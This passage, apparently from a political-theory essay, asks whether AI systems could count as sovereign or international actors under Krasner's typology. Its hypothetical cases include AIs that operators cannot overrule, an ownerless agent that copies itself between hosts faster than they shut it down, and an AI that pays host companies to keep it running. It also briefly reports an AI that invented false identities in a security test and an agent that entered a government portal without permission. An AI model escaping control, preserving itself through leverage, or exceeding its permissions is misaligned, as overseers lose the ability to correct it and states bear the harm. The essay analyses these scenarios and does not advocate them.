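An assessor who marks "yes" for exclusion in fact mistakes a brief episode for a standing capacity. The engineers stopped the agent in less than a day. Assessors who make this mistake usually leave the dates off the sheet, and a note reading "one port, nine hours" would have made the error obvious.

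The assessor also switched readings between rows. The interdependence control row uses the strict reading, in which the border is the Dutch frontier. The domestic control row uses the functional reading, in which the people under the agent's rules are the users of a booking system. The agent fails if the assessor uses either reading throughout. It fails the strict reading because it isn't a public authority, and the functional reading because exporters could leave too easily by booking through Antwerp. An assessor can spot this mistake by checking whether a word such as "border" changes meaning between rows, for example from a coastline to a login page.

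### Changing one assumption at a time

Some profiles depend heavily on a single assumption that may be doubtful. The table shows how changes, made one at a time, affect the payment-network AI's three "yes" marks.

| Change | Effect on the profile |
|---|---|
| The developer finds a reliable way to overrule the AI | All three "yes" marks become "no" |
| A rival network opens and carries two thirds of the refused payments | Both control marks fall to "partly" |
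| The AI stops holding deposits and fining banks | Domestic control falls to "no" |
| Most banks come to believe that it is entitled to fine them | Domestic authority rises to "yes" |
| One small state recognizes it | Recognition rises to "partly" |

The first row has by far the largest effect. It is also hard to check, because a developer might secretly keep access to the AI. An assessor who isn't sure should give two profiles, one for each possibility, because "partly" would wrongly suggest that the AI has half the control.

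Recognition may be harder to reverse than the other changes. *The Hole in the Whole* (Krasner, 2004) describes how new states accepted minority rights to gain recognition and often ignored them afterward, because recognition is hard to withdraw. If a state recognized an AI on condition that inspectors could examine its code, the AI might likewise stop admitting them once it was recognized.

The freight agent and the screening AI have identical profiles, but those profiles would differ if their operators could no longer overrule them. For the freight agent, only exclusion in fact would change to "yes". It still wouldn't regulate anyone, because exporters could book their freight elsewhere. The screening AI would also gain interdependence control on the functional reading, because nobody in Ghana could send money abroad without its approval. A regulator with time to inspect only one of them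 should choose the screening AI. The sheet should therefore note which single change would alter the profile most, and how likely that change is.

For the ownerless agent, the important assumption is how quickly hosts shut it down. Qu and colleagues give a condition for an agent that copies itself from host to host:

rate of new copies > rate of copies shut down

Suppose the agent has 40 copies, starts three more a day and loses two. After ten days it has 50. If the hosts begin to share information and shut down seven a day, the agent has a net loss of four copies a day, and the last one is gone within two weeks. The hosts could stop it only by acting together, so its mark for exclusion in fact depends partly on whether competing companies are willing to cooperate.

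### Can a partial profile last?

Krasner's work suggests that a mixed profile can last, without the entity gaining the missing marks or losing the ones it has. He argued in 1997 that almost all states are "semi-sovereigns", with the United States the most obvious exception, and that such entities can be viable if they have local allies.

*Problematic Sovereignty* (2001), edited by Krasner, examines several mixed cases, including Taiwan, Hong Kong and Bosnia. It argues that politicians have deliberately split sovereignty, creating semi-independent or semi-legal entities to settle particular disputes. Some of these arrangements have lasted a long time. Taiwan lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971 and still governs itself. Under the 1995 peace settlement, Bosnia is a recognized state, but a foreign official oversees the peace and can impose laws. One contributor wondered whether this was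 a "futile exercise" or an "emerging model". The official's post still existed thirty years after the settlement.

Hong Kong has done less well. China promised it a high degree of autonomy for fifty years from 1997, but in 2020 imposed a national security law without going through Hong Kong's legislature. Hong Kong had an acknowledged right to its autonomy but no way to make China respect it.

These cases are only weak evidence about AI, because each had some acknowledged right from the start. Hong Kong had a treaty, Bosnia had recognition, and Taiwan had citizens who accepted its government. The payment-network AI would have control but no such right. A closer comparison may be the Sicilian Mafia, which has taxed shopkeepers and settled disputes for well over a century without any legal right. But even the Mafia has relied on some local people thinking it was entitled to respect.

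Krasner's 2004 article offers a more general test. An arrangement lasts only if those with the power to upset it see no better alternative. The communist governments of Eastern Europe survived only as long as the Soviet army backed them. American influence in West Germany and Japan was more durable, partly because leading politicians there wanted democracy and capitalism anyway.

By this test, the payment-network AI would last until governments found a replacement they preferred. Thirty countries might put up with it for decades if building another network was expensive and each was afraid to leave first. It would be safer still if some of the banks made money from its rules and lobbied against a replacement. But those banks would be defending their profits, so their support would not earn the AI a mark for domestic authority.

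## Does the test measure actorhood?

The payment-network AI would clearly be an international actor, because thirty governments would have to plan around its decisions every day, yet it fails two of Krasner's four meanings of sovereignty. Somalia in the 1990s clearly met two of them but had no government to make decisions. If the test is meant to identify international actors, it seems to measure the wrong thing.

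### Two kinds of error

Used as a test of actorhood, the sheet would overlook some entities that act and count others that can't.

The test would overlook Moody's, a company that tells investors how likely governments and businesses are to repay their debts. *States, Sovereignty, and Diplomacy in the Information Age* (Rosenau, 1999) quotes an observer who thought the world had two superpowers: the United States, which can destroy a country with bombs, and Moody's, which can do it "by downgrading its bonds". The observer exaggerated, but a downgrade can be expensive. If Ghana borrows $1 billion and a downgrade adds two percentage points to the interest rate, Ghana pays $20 million more every year. Yet Moody's gets six "no" marks on the test. It can't stop anything at Ghana's border, Ghanaians don't live under its rules, and American courts can tell it how to run its business.

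The International Campaign to Ban Landmines had no more marks of sovereignty than Moody's, but it helped bring about a treaty that 122 states signed in December 1997. Al-Qaeda had no territory of its own in 2001, but its attack on the United States led to a twenty-year war in Afghanistan. Project Syndicate's *Rethinking Sovereignty* lists many other powerful actors without sovereignty, including drug cartels, banks and private equity funds. It says they outnumber states, in which case a test that excluded them all would miss most of the world's actors.

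Moody's and the landmine campaign have empty sheets partly because they work by persuasion, which the sheet has no mark for. Keohane defines persuasion as influencing people through argument, without force, threats or incentives. It can be indirect, as in his example of Martin Luther King's 1963 speech, which put pressure on President Kennedy by moving the public. A chatbot that talks to a hundred million voters could affect a trade treaty in much the same way without regulating or ruling anyone. But if the chatbot's maker chose what it argues for, the maker is doing the persuading.

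Estonia illustrates the opposite error. The Soviet Union annexed it in 1940, but the United States never accepted the annexation and kept recognizing Estonia as a state until it regained independence in 1991. For half a century, Estonia had some recognition and an acknowledged right to keep the Soviet Union out, though only a few diplomats abroad remained of its prewar government. Other states maintained its legal status, as they did for Somalia, which would not be an agent by Erskine's reasoning.

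### Actors that sovereignty doesn't bind

James Rosenau, an American political scientist, thought that world politics had split into a state-centric world of governments and a multi-centric world of companies, ethnic minorities, professional associations and social movements. Rosenau (1992), in *Le Nouvel ordre mondial*, argues that neither world dominates and that each responds to the other. His 1990 book *Turbulence in World Politics* calls states "sovereignty-bound" actors and the others "sovereignty-free".

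The word "bound" suggests that sovereignty is a burden as well as a privilege. In the 1999 essay, Rosenau observes that governments must deal with broad agendas and the well-being of the whole system, while most other actors have narrower concerns. Greenpeace can concentrate on whales and ignore health care, but Canada's government can't. An AI with an empty sheet might be sovereignty-free in this sense. With no population to feed or coastline to defend, it could put all its effort into one aim.

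Six "no" marks don't show that an AI is an actor, though, because a pocket calculator would get them too. Suppose two AI systems rate government bonds. One works inside Moody's, whose analysts can change any rating before it goes out. The other is an ownerless agent that sells ratings to pension funds, and nobody can change what it publishes. Both downgrade Ghana. Neither has any interdependence or domestic control, because investors decide for themselves whether to lend. But Ghana's finance minister could dispute the first rating with Moody's, and could dispute the second only with the agent itself. If the agent reached its rating by its own judgment, rather than by applying a formula left by a former owner, it would be an international actor and the AI inside Moody's would not.

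The sheet should therefore record the reason for each "no". If somebody else holds the power in question, that counts against the AI being an actor, but if the AI just doesn't regulate anyone, the question remains open.

Rosenau's distinction supports the case for an AI only by removing sovereignty as a requirement. The sovereignty-free actors he lists all consist of people, so he gives no reason to think that software could be one. He also underestimated states. In 1999 he wrote that the future of organized violence "largely precludes interstate war", and Russia's invasion of Ukraine has made that hard to believe. But his distinction doesn't depend on that forecast, since Moody's could be an actor even if states were as strong as ever.

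He also warns scholars about "conceptual jails", old concepts that lead them to treat states as the main source of action and make new actors hard to see. The sheet has this fault because it describes Moody's only by what the company lacks.

One response would be to call more things sovereign. Brauer and Haywood (2010), in *Non-state Sovereign Entrepreneurs and Non-territorial Sovereign Organizations*, do this for organizations that cross borders and try to supplement or replace some state powers. Philpott has a good objection to a similar proposal by other scholars, which is that if sovereignty could mean any assortment of privileges, the word would refer to "virtually any type of authority" and so to none in particular. It is clearer to call Moody's powerful but not sovereign, and the same goes for an AI.

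### Krasner's actors are rulers

Krasner did not offer his typology as a way to identify actors. In his separate theory of who acts, the actors are rulers, the people who govern states. According to Philpott, Krasner assumes that rulers everywhere want to stay in power and stay there by promoting their domestic constituents' interests. In this theory, sovereignty is a set of rules and capacities that rulers use when it helps them and otherwise disregard.

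Krasner borrows the theory's terms from James March and Johan Olsen, two theorists of organizations. A ruler who follows a "logic of consequences" asks which action will get her what she wants, while one who follows a "logic of appropriateness" asks what someone in her position is supposed to do. Krasner argues that rulers usually follow the logic of consequences in world politics, partly because their roles at home, such as party organizer or leader of an ethnic group, usually matter more to them than international rules.

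Keohane calls Krasner a "subversive Realist", meaning someone who starts from the view that states and power dominate world politics but keeps finding room for institutions and ideas. Krasner allows, for instance, that a sense of what is appropriate can also affect rulers. Keohane's example of a government acting on a norm is Britain's attack on Algiers in 1816. Britain lost more than a hundred men fighting pirates who hardly disrupted its shipping. It was trying to persuade other European governments to end the African slave trade and feared accusations of double standards if it let the pirates keep enslaving Europeans.

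Krasner could probably accept this case, because the rulers in his theory don't have to want land or money. Philpott notes that they may pursue human rights or a nationalist ideology if their constituents care about these. Unusual aims alone would therefore not disqualify an AI as a ruler.

The theory also means that the test scores a polity, while the actor is whoever runs it. International recognition, for example, belongs to France, not to its president. An AI could therefore have no recognition of its own and still be an actor in Krasner's sense, if it ran a polity that other states recognized.

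Suppose Malta's prime minister has followed an AI's advice on every treaty for ten years. The AI is only an adviser if she could ignore it tomorrow. But if her officials would obey the AI instead of her, it is much closer to being Malta's ruler, and it could make treaties through Malta's legal standing even if no state had recognized an AI.

### Aims and constituents

To be a ruler in Krasner's sense, an AI would need aims of its own. Keohane distinguishes preferences from strategies. A company may prefer a quota on foreign goods to a tariff, but lobby for a tariff because the government will never agree to a quota. It has changed its strategy but not its preferences. AI systems already choose strategies, as the Anthropic model did when it invented false identities during a security test. But a ruler also has preferences that nobody else can set at will.

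It would be difficult to tell whether an AI had such preferences. Keohane describes the same difficulty with governments. A leader who sincerely accepts a norm and one who only pretends to may behave identically, and the political scientist Beth Simmons calls the pretense "social camouflage". China's growing interest in multilateral institutions, for example, might reflect changed beliefs, or just the benefits of trade. An AI that does what its developer wants might share the developer's aims, or it might have other aims and expect retraining if it shows them. The most informative cases are those where obeying the developer and pursuing some other aim would lead to different actions.

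An AI would also need constituents, people whose support keeps it in power and whose interests it must therefore serve. Suppose the payment-network AI runs on the computers of ten companies in different countries. No single company can stop it, but it would fail if seven of them withdrew, so it pays them all twice the market rate to keep their support. These companies would be its constituents, roughly as generals are a dictator's. The millions of people whose wages pass through the network would not be, because they cannot remove it. This kind of rule would be unattractive, but many human rulers have also depended on a small group and neglected everyone else.

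The ownerless translation agent is a weaker case. It has to please its customers, but so does a bakery, and a bakery doesn't rule the people who buy its bread. Because the agent has no polity to run, it could be an actor in Rosenau's sense but not a ruler.

No current AI system seems to qualify as a ruler. Developers can still change the aims of the models they run, and the AI agents that have acted without permission had no constituents.

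### Whether the rules create the players

Philpott argues that Krasner overlooked the most important thing about sovereignty, which is that its norms create the polities that rulers govern. Some rules regulate an activity that would exist anyway, as speed limits regulate driving. Others, which philosophers call constitutive rules, make the activity possible. Without the rules of chess, for example, a bishop would be only a piece of carved wood. In Philpott's view, the norms of sovereignty are constitutive, and they are why the legitimate members of the international system are states rather than tribes, churches or baronies.

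His best evidence is how states complain. At the Washington Conference in 1921, China asked other countries, several of which held leases and special rights on its territory, to respect its territorial integrity and independence. The request made sense only because governments shared the idea that a state was entitled to these things. If somebody seized the payment-network AI's computers, the AI might be able to defend itself, but it could not appeal to any such entitlement, because no government would regard the seizure as a violation of its sovereignty.

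On Philpott's view, then, an AI that had control but no standing would not be a member of the international system. It would be further from membership than Somaliland was before Israel recognized it, because other governments would have to accept a new kind of member, not just one more state.

Governments have sometimes changed the rules this much. Philpott's examples include the creation of the European Union and the United Nations' declaration that colonialism was illegitimate. But Keohane argues that norms have little effect until somebody promotes them, usually governments, campaigners or international organizations. A norm that admitted AI systems would need similar backers. The most likely backer might be a government that already depended on an AI and wanted others to honor its agreements with that AI.

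Krasner disagreed with Philpott's general point. He concluded that the international system "does not have constitutive rules" because states, unlike chess players, can break the rules and stay in the game. Philpott replies that the system is more like a casual game of basketball on a vacant lot. The players foul one another constantly, but there could be no fouls without rules defining the game.

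Krasner never applied his view to an AI without standing, so we have to infer his answer from what he wrote about states. He would probably say that rulers decide who may take part in international politics and have admitted outsiders whenever it suited them. India, for example, was a founding member of the United Nations while Britain still ruled it. He would probably add that a strong enough AI could affect events even if no one admitted it, since he held that when actors disagree about norms, "clubs can always be trump".

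The second part of this answer is more convincing than the first. India joined the United Nations two years before independence, when governments already expected it to become a state soon. That is a poor precedent for admitting an AI, which nobody expects to become a state. But the United States went to war with al-Qaeda even though it was never a member of the international system. So even if Philpott's argument shows that an AI could lack membership, it doesn't show that governments could ignore it.

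Even if leaders care only about consequences, an AI's lack of standing would still be a handicap. Keohane argues that constitutive norms matter to such leaders because these norms create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. When Iceland signs a fishing treaty with Japan, both governments know what they have promised and how other governments will regard a breach. If an AI offered Japan the same treaty, Japan would have to guess whether anyone else would treat it as binding.

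### Writers who already call AI an actor

Some scholars think AI has already become an international actor. A 2026 Russian article, *The Phenomenon of Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Modern International Processes*, concludes that AI is becoming a full participant in international relations and "gradually acquiring subjectivity". "Subjectivity" here means roughly the capacity to act as an independent party, not inner experience.

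The findings in the article's abstract don't support this conclusion. They are that AI is "actively used in diplomacy", affects how countries fight wars and provides new instruments of geopolitical influence. Diplomats and governments are the ones using it, so the influence is theirs. The study also analyzes official documents and media coverage, which can show that officials increasingly talk about AI as a participant. That wouldn't show that AI is one, since people also talk about "the markets" as if they had opinions.

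Mahmoudi and Moradinasab (2024) give a fuller argument in *تحليل العلاقة بين الذكاء الاصطناعي والدول الفاشلة*, a study of AI and failed states. They note that rebel groups such as the Taliban can take so much control from a government that the state fails. They expect governments to lose control of AI as well, because it is autonomous and unpredictable. They conclude that AI is a "new actor" that could make states fail much as rebels do, and that it could be more harmful than the Islamic State group because it would affect every country. They also ask readers to imagine an AI in control of territory.

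Most of their actual cases involve biased software or the misuse of personal data. In each case, people or organizations made the important decisions.

| Case | What the software did | Who was in charge |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS in Wisconsin | Estimated an offender's risk of committing another crime | A judge, who set the sentence |
| Dutch welfare system | Flagged people who might be committing fraud | The government, until a court stopped it in 2020 |
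| Amazon's hiring tool | Rated applicants and favored men | Amazon, which later abandoned it |
| Cambridge Analytica | Used Facebook data to predict how people would vote | The company's consultants |

The Dutch case is evidence against the argument. A court ordered a government to stop using software, and the government stopped. The state fully controlled the software, even though it had used it badly.

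Mahmoudi and Moradinasab concede much of this. They write that "there is always someone behind AI", whether a state, a company or a person, and that treating AI as a new actor in international law may be premature. They still predict that the law will eventually have to hold AI itself responsible, and point out that in 2002 the Security Council referred to the responsibility of rebel groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. This is a reasonable precedent for holding a non-state entity responsible, but the rebels had commanders who could receive the Council's demands and decide whether to comply.

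Their comparison with Covid-19 weakens their case further. They argue that the pandemic made every state a failed state, because none could control it, and that AI may do the same. Calling Germany a failed state in 2020 makes the term almost meaningless. More importantly, the virus overwhelmed governments without deciding anything. If AI caused states to fail in that way, it would be a hazard and not an actor, and comparing it to rebels would be a mistake.

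Better evidence has appeared since they wrote. The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal was not simply the tool of someone who wanted to break in, but it was still working on OpenAI's task, and Australia held the company responsible. The case is closer to an AI deciding for itself than anything in the table, though it is still far from an AI with a foreign policy.

### What the sheet can tell a government

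The sheet is useful for showing what kind of power an entity has, whose power it is, and what standing the entity lacks. This is a more limited purpose than identifying actors, but a government that has to respond to an AI needs to know all three things, and it would learn very little from the word "actor".

Both sheets show that the raters have no control over Ghana's borrowing, so after the two downgrades Ghana's finance ministry can still try to persuade investors by publishing better figures. The sheet for the AI inside Moody's lists Moody's as the holder of whatever power there is, so the ministry can ask the company's analysts to correct a mistake. The ownerless agent's sheet lists no holder, so the ministry would have to send its corrections to the agent or ask the pension funds to stop buying the ratings.

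Standing matters if neither approach works. The agent isn't recognized as a state, so it couldn't claim a state's immunity if Ghana sought a court order in the country where the agent's computers are. Ghana would need that country's cooperation to enforce the order, because the country is a recognized state.

The payment-network AI would call for a different response, because it controls what crosses borders. Better figures wouldn't get a refused payment through, so Ghana would need another route for its money. While that route was being built, Ghana might have to negotiate with the AI, and it would first need to find out who, if anyone, could overrule the AI's promises.
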